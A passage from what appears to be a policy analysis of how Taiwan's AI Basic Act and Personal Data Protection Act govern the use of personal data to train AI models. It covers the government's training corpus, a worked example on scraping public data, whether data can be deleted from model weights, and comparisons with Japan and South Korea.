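Supporters of a strong reading of Article 11 can point to the legislators' explanation, which lists the reasonable use of training data among the areas where AI inevitably conflicts with older law. In *Taiwan's strategic leap into AI*, Ken-Ying Tseng also expects the Act to guide future legal interpretation. A regulator choosing between two defensible readings of the PDPA could cite Article 11 in favour of the more permissive one, for example when deciding whether a company's original purpose for collecting customer records covers training a model.

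Article 11 cannot supply a legal basis for collecting or using personal data where the PDPA provides none. It is also subject to a condition that brings in the Article 4 principles of data minimisation and privacy. Chang Chung-hsin argues, in relation to copyright, that Taiwan's general law on legislation gives priority to the more specific statute and has no rule placing basic acts above other laws. The same reasoning applies to personal data. Although the AI Basic Act could be seen as the more specific statute for AI, it has no rules of its own on when someone may collect or use personal data, and so contains no specific rule that could take priority over the PDPA.

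The 2022 judgment is a further obstacle, because if the PDPA was too general to authorise the health insurance database, a preference for new technology would be a much weaker justification for restricting privacy.

Even if the clause does not override the PDPA, it could still cause problems. Chang notes that it does not identify the "relevant" rules or the "other" rules they may conflict with. Ministries could therefore apply it differently, and businesses would not know how much legal force it has until a court ruled on it.

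### Consulting a commission that does not exist

Article 14 depends on having a data protection authority to consult, but the PDPC is still waiting for its organic act. The obvious substitute is the Preparatory Office, which can give a ministry useful legal advice but not an independent check, because it belongs to the cabinet.

Two accounts of the Act's first months mention no consultations under Article 14, but they describe other discussions. Chambers reported in May 2026 that MODA had begun talks with the labour, health and education ministries and the financial regulator about a checklist for AI risks. In June, Yu and colleagues listed draft guidelines on web crawlers and on labelling AI-generated content, along with planned guidance for schools and employers. Some Article 14 consultations may have taken place in private, since the Act does not require regulators to publish them. The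 closest public example is the Preparatory Office's opinion on the proposed medical AI sandbox.

MODA's risk framework is a good occasion for ministries to start consulting the Preparatory Office. It took effect on 7 July 2026 and divides AI risks into three groups and 20 subcategories, CNA reported. The groups cover flaws in a system's design, problems in its operation and use by people, and its effects on society and the environment. Ministries are to list the uses of AI in their fields, assess the risks and then review their regulations. If they consult the Preparatory Office only after drafting new rules, they will find it harder to reduce the amount of data those rules allow.

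### The January 2028 deadline

Article 18 requires the government to review its laws and administrative measures against the Act. Where these conflict with the Act, or where no law applies, the government has until 14 January 2028, two years after the Act took effect, to pass, amend or repeal laws and improve its practices.

The 2024 draft required a review but set no deadline. The Judicial Reform Foundation criticised this as a way of postponing the difficult questions, and pointed out that the basic acts on communications and the ocean set two-year deadlines and the one on indigenous peoples three years. Parliament's two-year limit answers that objection, but the Act attaches no consequence to missing it, and the state has already missed the Constitutional Court's deadline. Ministries can revise their own regulations, but only parliament can amend the PDPA or pass a new data law.

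Article 18 also sets a temporary rule. Until new legislation is in place, the responsible ministry must consult the NSTC and apply the AI Basic Act to matters that existing rules do not cover. The rule does not mention the data protection authority, so a ministry facing an unregulated use of personal data would also have to read Article 14 to see that privacy officials should be involved. The rule does not apply to uses that the PDPA already prohibits.

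### The bill to open and share data

MODA's main way of implementing Article 13 is a bill to promote the innovative use of data, which it started work on before the AI Basic Act passed. The June 2025 consultation draft (*促進資料創新利用發展條例草案*) covers all electronic data that government agencies create or obtain in their work. It also encourages companies and other private holders to share their data.

| Route | Who provides data to whom | Main terms in the 2025 draft |
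|---|---|---|
| Open data | Government agencies to anyone | Free, for any purpose, including AI development |
| Sharing between agencies | One agency to another | On request, to cut costs, improve services or plan policy |
| Industry sharing | Companies to each other or to the government | Voluntary; between companies, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms |
| Data altruism | Any holder to users with a public-interest aim, through an agency or non-profit body | Voluntary and unpaid |

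Agencies would have to open data that they already publish or release on request under the freedom of information law. They could refuse if opening the data would obstruct their work or infringe someone's rights, secrets or legitimate interests, or if they had another good reason. They could also share data with outsiders on narrower terms, with a fee, limits on use or a right to withdraw permission.

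Article 4 of the draft leaves all questions about personal data to the PDPA, so a request from another agency would not by itself justify handing over personal records. The receiving agency would need a legal basis for collecting them, and the agency holding them would need one for secondary use. The draft also requires the data protection authority to help agencies avoid unnecessary use of personal data. Article 14 of the AI Basic Act is similar, but under the draft the authority must take an active part rather than wait for a regulator to consult it.

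Parts of the draft are less protective. If two agencies disagree about sharing data, their common superior decides. If they have no common superior, an advisory council mediates. The data protection authority has no formal role in these disputes. Operators of data altruism schemes must be capable of protecting personal data, but registering with MODA and adopting extra privacy measures are optional. These requirements are weak for schemes that could handle health data.

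Under the draft, officials who break the law while opening data would not be personally liable unless they acted intentionally or with gross negligence, although their agency would remain liable. MODA wants to stop officials from withholding useful data for fear of blame. That aim is reasonable when the mistake is a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, but more doubtful when a released file exposes thousands of people. An agency could stop supplying a dataset if the law later restricted it, but the draft has no procedure for recalling copies that developers have already downloaded.

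Copyright specialists also worry about the draft's breadth. Chang Chung-hsin points out that the data an agency has "obtained" includes other people's work, and fears that officials could rely on Article 11 of the AI Basic Act to release it as open data. The draft protects personal data somewhat better than copyrighted work, because it refers to the PDPA in a binding article but mentions copyright law only in the explanatory notes.

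At a culture ministry meeting in July 2025, the adviser Tai Hao-chun (戴豪君) observed that EU open data rules give libraries, museums and archives many exemptions and let them charge fees with a profit margin (*文化資料開放諮詢小組第10屆第1次會議會議紀錄*, 2025). That December, Tai objected to the ministry's proposed amendment to the bill, which referred to "existing rules", and thought the bill should specify which laws it meant (文化部, 2026). The same criticism fits Article 11 of the AI Basic Act.

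MODA took comments from 16 June to 15 August 2025 and submitted the bill to the cabinet in March 2026, according to its page on the *Data Innovation & Utilization Act (Draft)*. It may have changed the text before submitting it. In slides for local governments that month, MODA named the bill as one of the legal foundations for a public AI training corpus. The corpus has since opened for contributions, but the bill had not advanced by late October 2026, when Lin still described it as a draft and gave the March submission as its latest recorded step. If the cabinet approves the bill, parliament must still pass it, and under the 2025 draft the cabinet would then set the date it takes effect.

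## Training AI models on personal information

Neither the AI Basic Act nor the 2025 amendments to the PDPA gives AI developers a separate legal basis for using personal data. Anyone who trains a model on personal data must still meet the conditions in Articles 6, 16, 19 and 20 of the PDPA, which the amendments left unchanged. Article 51 extends these conditions to organisations abroad that handle Taiwanese citizens' data, although a regulator would struggle to inspect or fine a foreign company with no office in Taiwan.

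### A worked example

Suppose a Taiwanese company is building a Traditional Chinese language model. It copies public social media posts, some of which mention illness, and the public trade mark register, which includes owners' names and addresses. Copying and storing the text counts as collection and processing, which need a legal basis under Article 19, or under Article 6 if the data is sensitive. Training may count as "use", which Article 20 limits to the purpose of the original collection.

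Article 19 allows companies to collect data that is "lawfully made public". The Preparatory Office read that phrase narrowly in a letter of 20 April 2026 (個人資料保護委員會籌備處, 2026). The Intellectual Property Office had asked whether trade mark agents could take names and addresses from the trade mark register for marketing. The Preparatory Office replied that the phrase covers only data published under a statute or under a regulation that a statute specifically authorises. The Trademark Act requires a public register, but the names and addresses appear there because of an implementing rule made under a general power, so agents could hardly rely on this basis for collecting them. The letter does not discuss AI, but a developer copying the register would face the same objection.

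The company could instead rely on the basis for data from a "generally available source", for which the letter gives government gazettes as an example. However, it must delete the data or stop using it once it learns that the person has a clearly weightier interest in preventing its use. A sole trader would rarely have such an interest in a shop address, but might in a home address.

A company that relies on a generally available source also has a duty to notify under Article 9. Before processing or using data it obtained indirectly, it must tell the people concerned where the data came from and what it is for. The Act exempts lawfully public data, but the exemption uses the same wording that the Preparatory Office has interpreted narrowly. The Act also exempts companies that cannot reach the people concerned, but a company that holds their addresses would struggle to rely on this. Writing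 to every trade mark owner would cost far more than the names are worth as training data, so it makes more sense to remove the names before training.

A company may collect what people have made public about themselves, including on social media, and Article 6 has a matching exception for sensitive data. If someone writes openly about their own chemotherapy, the developer therefore has a basis for copying the post. The exception does not cover a post about a sister's chemotherapy, because the sister did not publish it. The developer could treat ordinary facts about the sister as data from a generally available source, but Article 6 has no such exception for medical data. Unless another exception applies, collecting that information is unlawful, even if many people have already read the post. Automated collection tools cannot reliably tell the two kinds of post apart.

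| Legal basis | Names and addresses in the register | Posts about the author | Posts about someone else's medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made public by the person or by law | Probably unavailable after the April 2026 letter | Available, even for sensitive data | Available only if the patient or the law made it public |
| Generally available source | Available unless the owner has a weightier interest | Available for ordinary data | Unavailable |
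| Consent | Needed from each owner | Needed from each author | Needed in writing from the patient |
| Academic research | Unavailable to companies | Unavailable to companies | Unavailable to companies |

Consent would solve much of this, but a company copying text from the web can seldom get it. The PDPA presumes that people consent to collection if they supply their data after receiving notice and do not object, but the people in copied posts have not supplied the company with any data. Huang Yun-wei, who chairs an association of internal auditors, points out in *AI時代的個資與隱私權新課題* (黃允暐, 2025) that developers cannot realistically ask permission for each of hundreds of millions of posts.

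A university could use the research basis if its work served the public interest and the data, either as supplied to it or as disclosed by it, did not identify anyone. Research using medical data must also concern medicine, health or crime prevention, and a general-purpose language model would not clearly meet that condition. A university that released a model that could reproduce patients' names would also have trouble showing that the data it disclosed did not identify anyone.

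The company in this example can at least name AI training as its purpose from the start. A retailer that collected addresses for deliveries needs a further basis under Article 20 to train a chatbot on them, such as separate consent, a benefit to the customer, or necessity for the public interest. Article 20 does not list public availability as a basis.

Civil claims could cost a developer more than fines. If people cannot easily prove their loss, a court may award each of them NT$500 to NT$20,000 per incident, with the total normally capped at NT$200 million. A qualifying foundation or association can sue on behalf of 20 or more people. If 100,000 people won the minimum award, the developer would owe NT$50 million, 100 times the maximum fine for a single act of unlawful collection. The developer could avoid liability by proving that it did not act intentionally or negligently.

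### Deleting data from a trained model

Under Article 11, people can demand that a company delete data it collected unlawfully. The company has 30 days to decide, and may extend that by another 30. It can find and delete a post in its training text, but removing the data from the model is harder. A model consists of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts to improve its predictions, and no particular weight corresponds to a person's name or address.

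The PDPA defines a "personal data file" as a systematically built collection of personal data that someone can search and organise, by machine or otherwise. A model's weights fit this definition poorly, because nobody can list the people in them or look up one person's entry. But models can reproduce parts of their training data. Huang describes attacks that extract email addresses and identity numbers from generative models, or reconstruct patients' faces from models trained on medical images. Under the Constitutional Court's broad test of traceability, such a model arguably contains personal data, even if it is not a personal data file.

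Whether a model's weights count as a personal data file matters under Article 25, which lets the authority order the deletion of personal data files and the destruction of unlawfully collected personal data. If the weights are not a file, the authority can use the deletion power only on the stored training text, and it can order the weights destroyed only if they still contain unlawfully collected data. The authority can also forbid a company to use personal data, which would let it stop a model from giving out people's details without deciding whether the weights are a file. Because it must choose the measure that harms the company least, it would probably prefer a filter on the model's answers to the destruction of the model.

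A filter would not remove the data's influence on the weights. Huang considers it almost impossible to remove one person's data from a trained model and guarantee that it no longer affects the results. The developer could retrain the model without the data, but few individual claims would justify the cost. Neither the PDPA nor the April 2026 letter mentions model weights, so anyone arguing about deletion has to start from these general definitions.

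### How the government gathers training data

The Control Yuan's investigation of TAIDE, the state-backed language model, suggests that personal data rules were not the main obstacle to building it. The team had to approach agencies one at a time. MODA supplied about 1,692 datasets after a meeting in August 2023, but the team used none of them, and MODA did not know what had happened to them. Most open government data was statistics and lists, whereas training a language model requires continuous text. Some agencies had bought website text from contractors but had acquired only the right to display it. The state-funded Central News Agency (CNA) charged for its material, while the private outlet ETtoday offered its own for free.

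The investigators nevertheless thought the project was urgent. The NSTC estimated that Traditional Chinese made up less than 0.1% of OpenAI's training data. In October 2023, a Taiwanese research institute withdrew a model after a dispute over its answers and its use of Chinese training data. TAIDE had gone from six full-time engineers to two.

MODA opened a public training corpus at the end of 2025. By August 2026 it held about 5,000 datasets and more than 2 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process. SETN (三立新聞網, 2026) reported in *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫* that 59 individuals and organisations, including the computer maker ASUS, had applied to use it. By October the corpus held 7,161 datasets, only 111 of them from private sources, according to 數位時代's *台灣主權AI語料庫僅1%來自民間！想讓AI懂台灣，為何這麼難？* (2026).

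In its March 2026 slides for local governments, MODA asks for local histories, council reports, official publications and answers to common questions from citizens' hotlines. Agencies must de-identify replies to citizens' messages before contributing them. They may also release documents containing restricted information if they can remove the restricted parts. Names are easier to remove than other identifying details. For example, a complaint about noise from the only karaoke bar in a village can identify both the owner and the neighbour without naming either.

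The slides cover copyright in much more detail, explaining how agencies can work out who owns each text and which of two licences to choose. The general open data licence is irrevocable and permits use for any purpose. The other permits only AI training, and users must apply for access. Neither licence provides a legal basis under the PDPA for releasing personal details in a text. For example, an agency might own all the rights in a local history and still need a legal basis for releasing the information it contains about living people.

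MODA promises that private contributions to the corpus will be voluntary, will require explicit permission and can be withdrawn, as Lin Cheng-chih reported in October. These promises help authors and publishers, who decide whether to contribute a book, but someone described in the book has to rely on the PDPA. Taking a work out of the corpus does not remove it from models that developers have already trained.

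### What developers, lawyers and rights groups want

Developers have publicly complained mostly about copyright. In July 2025, CNA filed a criminal complaint against a doctoral student who had shared a free Chinese-language dataset containing 140,000 of its news items. They settled, and the student apologised and took down the whole dataset. Wu Che-yu, who founded an open collection of articles about Taiwan, told 數位時代 that the team discards anything with even a slight risk of infringement. Li Po-feng, who chairs the Open Culture Foundation, wants the government to list which training uses of copyrighted work are fair. Such a list would not cover whether a developer may process the personal data in that work.

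Officials want more training data but also want companies to hold less personal information. In November 2026, after a series of leaks, the digital minister told legislators that companies should avoid collecting personal data they do not need, 報新聞 reported. The two aims conflict when the useful training data is personal, such as hospital records or customers' conversations, though not when it consists of official reports or old books.

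The conflict is sharpest over health data. Before the September 2026 hearing on a medical AI sandbox, Liu Han-hsi had proposed a version of the idea in *從人工智慧基本法邁向值得信任的數位健康生態系* (劉汗曦, 2026), with a dedicated law and an office in the health ministry to run supervised trials. Patients could use an app to see who wanted their data and give or withdraw permission. Researchers could test federated learning, in which hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records, and differential privacy, which adds statistical noise to hide each person's contribution. Regulators would observe the risks on a small scale before changing the general law.

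Liu doubts that the PDPC would have enough staff to supervise every use of health data, and wants hospitals and universities to set up their own governance bodies, subject to outside checks. That would spread the work, but a hospital reviewing its own AI project has an interest in approving it. The trials would also need a legal basis. Article 6 of the PDPA allows the use of sensitive data where a statute expressly permits it, so a dedicated law could provide that basis, but a sandbox set up by ministerial guidelines could not.

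Rights groups have recent grounds for distrust. In 2024, the health insurer agreed to pay for gene sequencing for cancer patients, which could cost tens of thousands of Taiwan dollars, but planned to require patients to consent to uploading their results. Civic groups objected that patients would have to give up their genetic data to get treatment. The insurer dropped the consent form and limited the upload to pathology reports for checking claims, excluding the raw genetic data. Liu argues that consent given under such pressure would not have been voluntary. An app for giving and withdrawing permission would not fix this if care still depended on consent.

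### Exceptions in Japan and South Korea

Japan's parliament amended its privacy law in July 2026 to allow some AI development without consent. The regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, explains the exception in *政令・規則の整備に向けた基本的な考え方（案）について②* (個人情報保護委員会, 2026). Companies will be able to share personal data to compile statistics, and for AI development that counts as compiling statistics. They will also be able to collect sensitive information that is already public, including by copying it from websites. The resulting model must not retain any link to specific individuals.

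Developers must publish their names and describe what they are building. They may not use the data for anything else, generally may not pass it on, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Companies sharing data must agree in writing to use it only for the permitted purpose. People can ask a developer to stop using their data or to erase it. The commission was still drafting the detailed rules in October 2026.

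The Japanese exception depends on developers being able to break the link between a model and the people in its training data. The upper house committee therefore asked the government to take account of the risk that a model could identify someone or infer sensitive facts about them. It also asked the commission to monitor what developers publish. In a September 2026 article for Toyo Keizai, Yuasa Harumichi warned that using data without consent raises the risk of privacy violations and crime.

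South Korea's exception allows developers to use personal data without first anonymising or pseudonymising it. The law takes effect on 9 March 2027, and the privacy commission published a draft decree on 23 November 2026. Under the draft, developers would have to appoint a responsible person and destroy data they no longer needed (Park Jin-young [박진영], *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정*, 2026). The draft also sets out how the commission would review and decide on applications. For high-risk technology, developers would have to assess the dangers beforehand and strictly control access (Park Jin-young, *AI 개발에 개인정보 활용 길 열려*, 2026). The commission's plan for 2027 to 2029 would expand the use of personal data for AI training and create a single system for helping victims of privacy violations (Seo Hyo-bin [서효빈], *개보위, AI 시대 개인정보 청사진 공개*, 2026).

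Outside the exception, ordinary Korean rules still apply. A company might give customer records to an outside AI service whose provider then trains its own model on them. The law professor Cho Soo-young argued that this may be unlawful without the customers' consent or another legal basis, as Choi Hyo-kyung (최효경, 2026) reported in *업무 위탁 개인 정보, AI가 학습했다면 위법 소지*. The customers cannot switch off training in the settings because the account belongs to the company. Taiwanese companies using such services face a similar question under Article 20 of the PDPA.

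### Whether Taiwan plans something similar

Taiwan's recent laws and published drafts contain no comparable exception. The medical sandbox comes closest, but it covers only one field and had not become a formal bill by September 2026. Huang has called for a chapter on AI in the PDPA, with rules on transparency and on what makes training data lawful. The Preparatory Office has postponed a wider revision of the Act, although the AI Basic Act's January 2028 deadline could bring it forward.

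The shortage of Chinese text can make the case for a general exception look stronger than it is. The PDPA already lets companies collect much ordinary personal data from public sources, and TAIDE's difficulties mainly had other causes. An exception would matter most for customer records and sensitive information about third parties, where the potential harm to people is greatest.

A Japanese-style rule would let the company in the example copy the post about the sister's chemotherapy, provided the finished model could not be used to identify her. A regulator would have to check this. Japan and South Korea have commissions to do so, but in Taiwan the task would currently fall to whichever ministry regulates the company.
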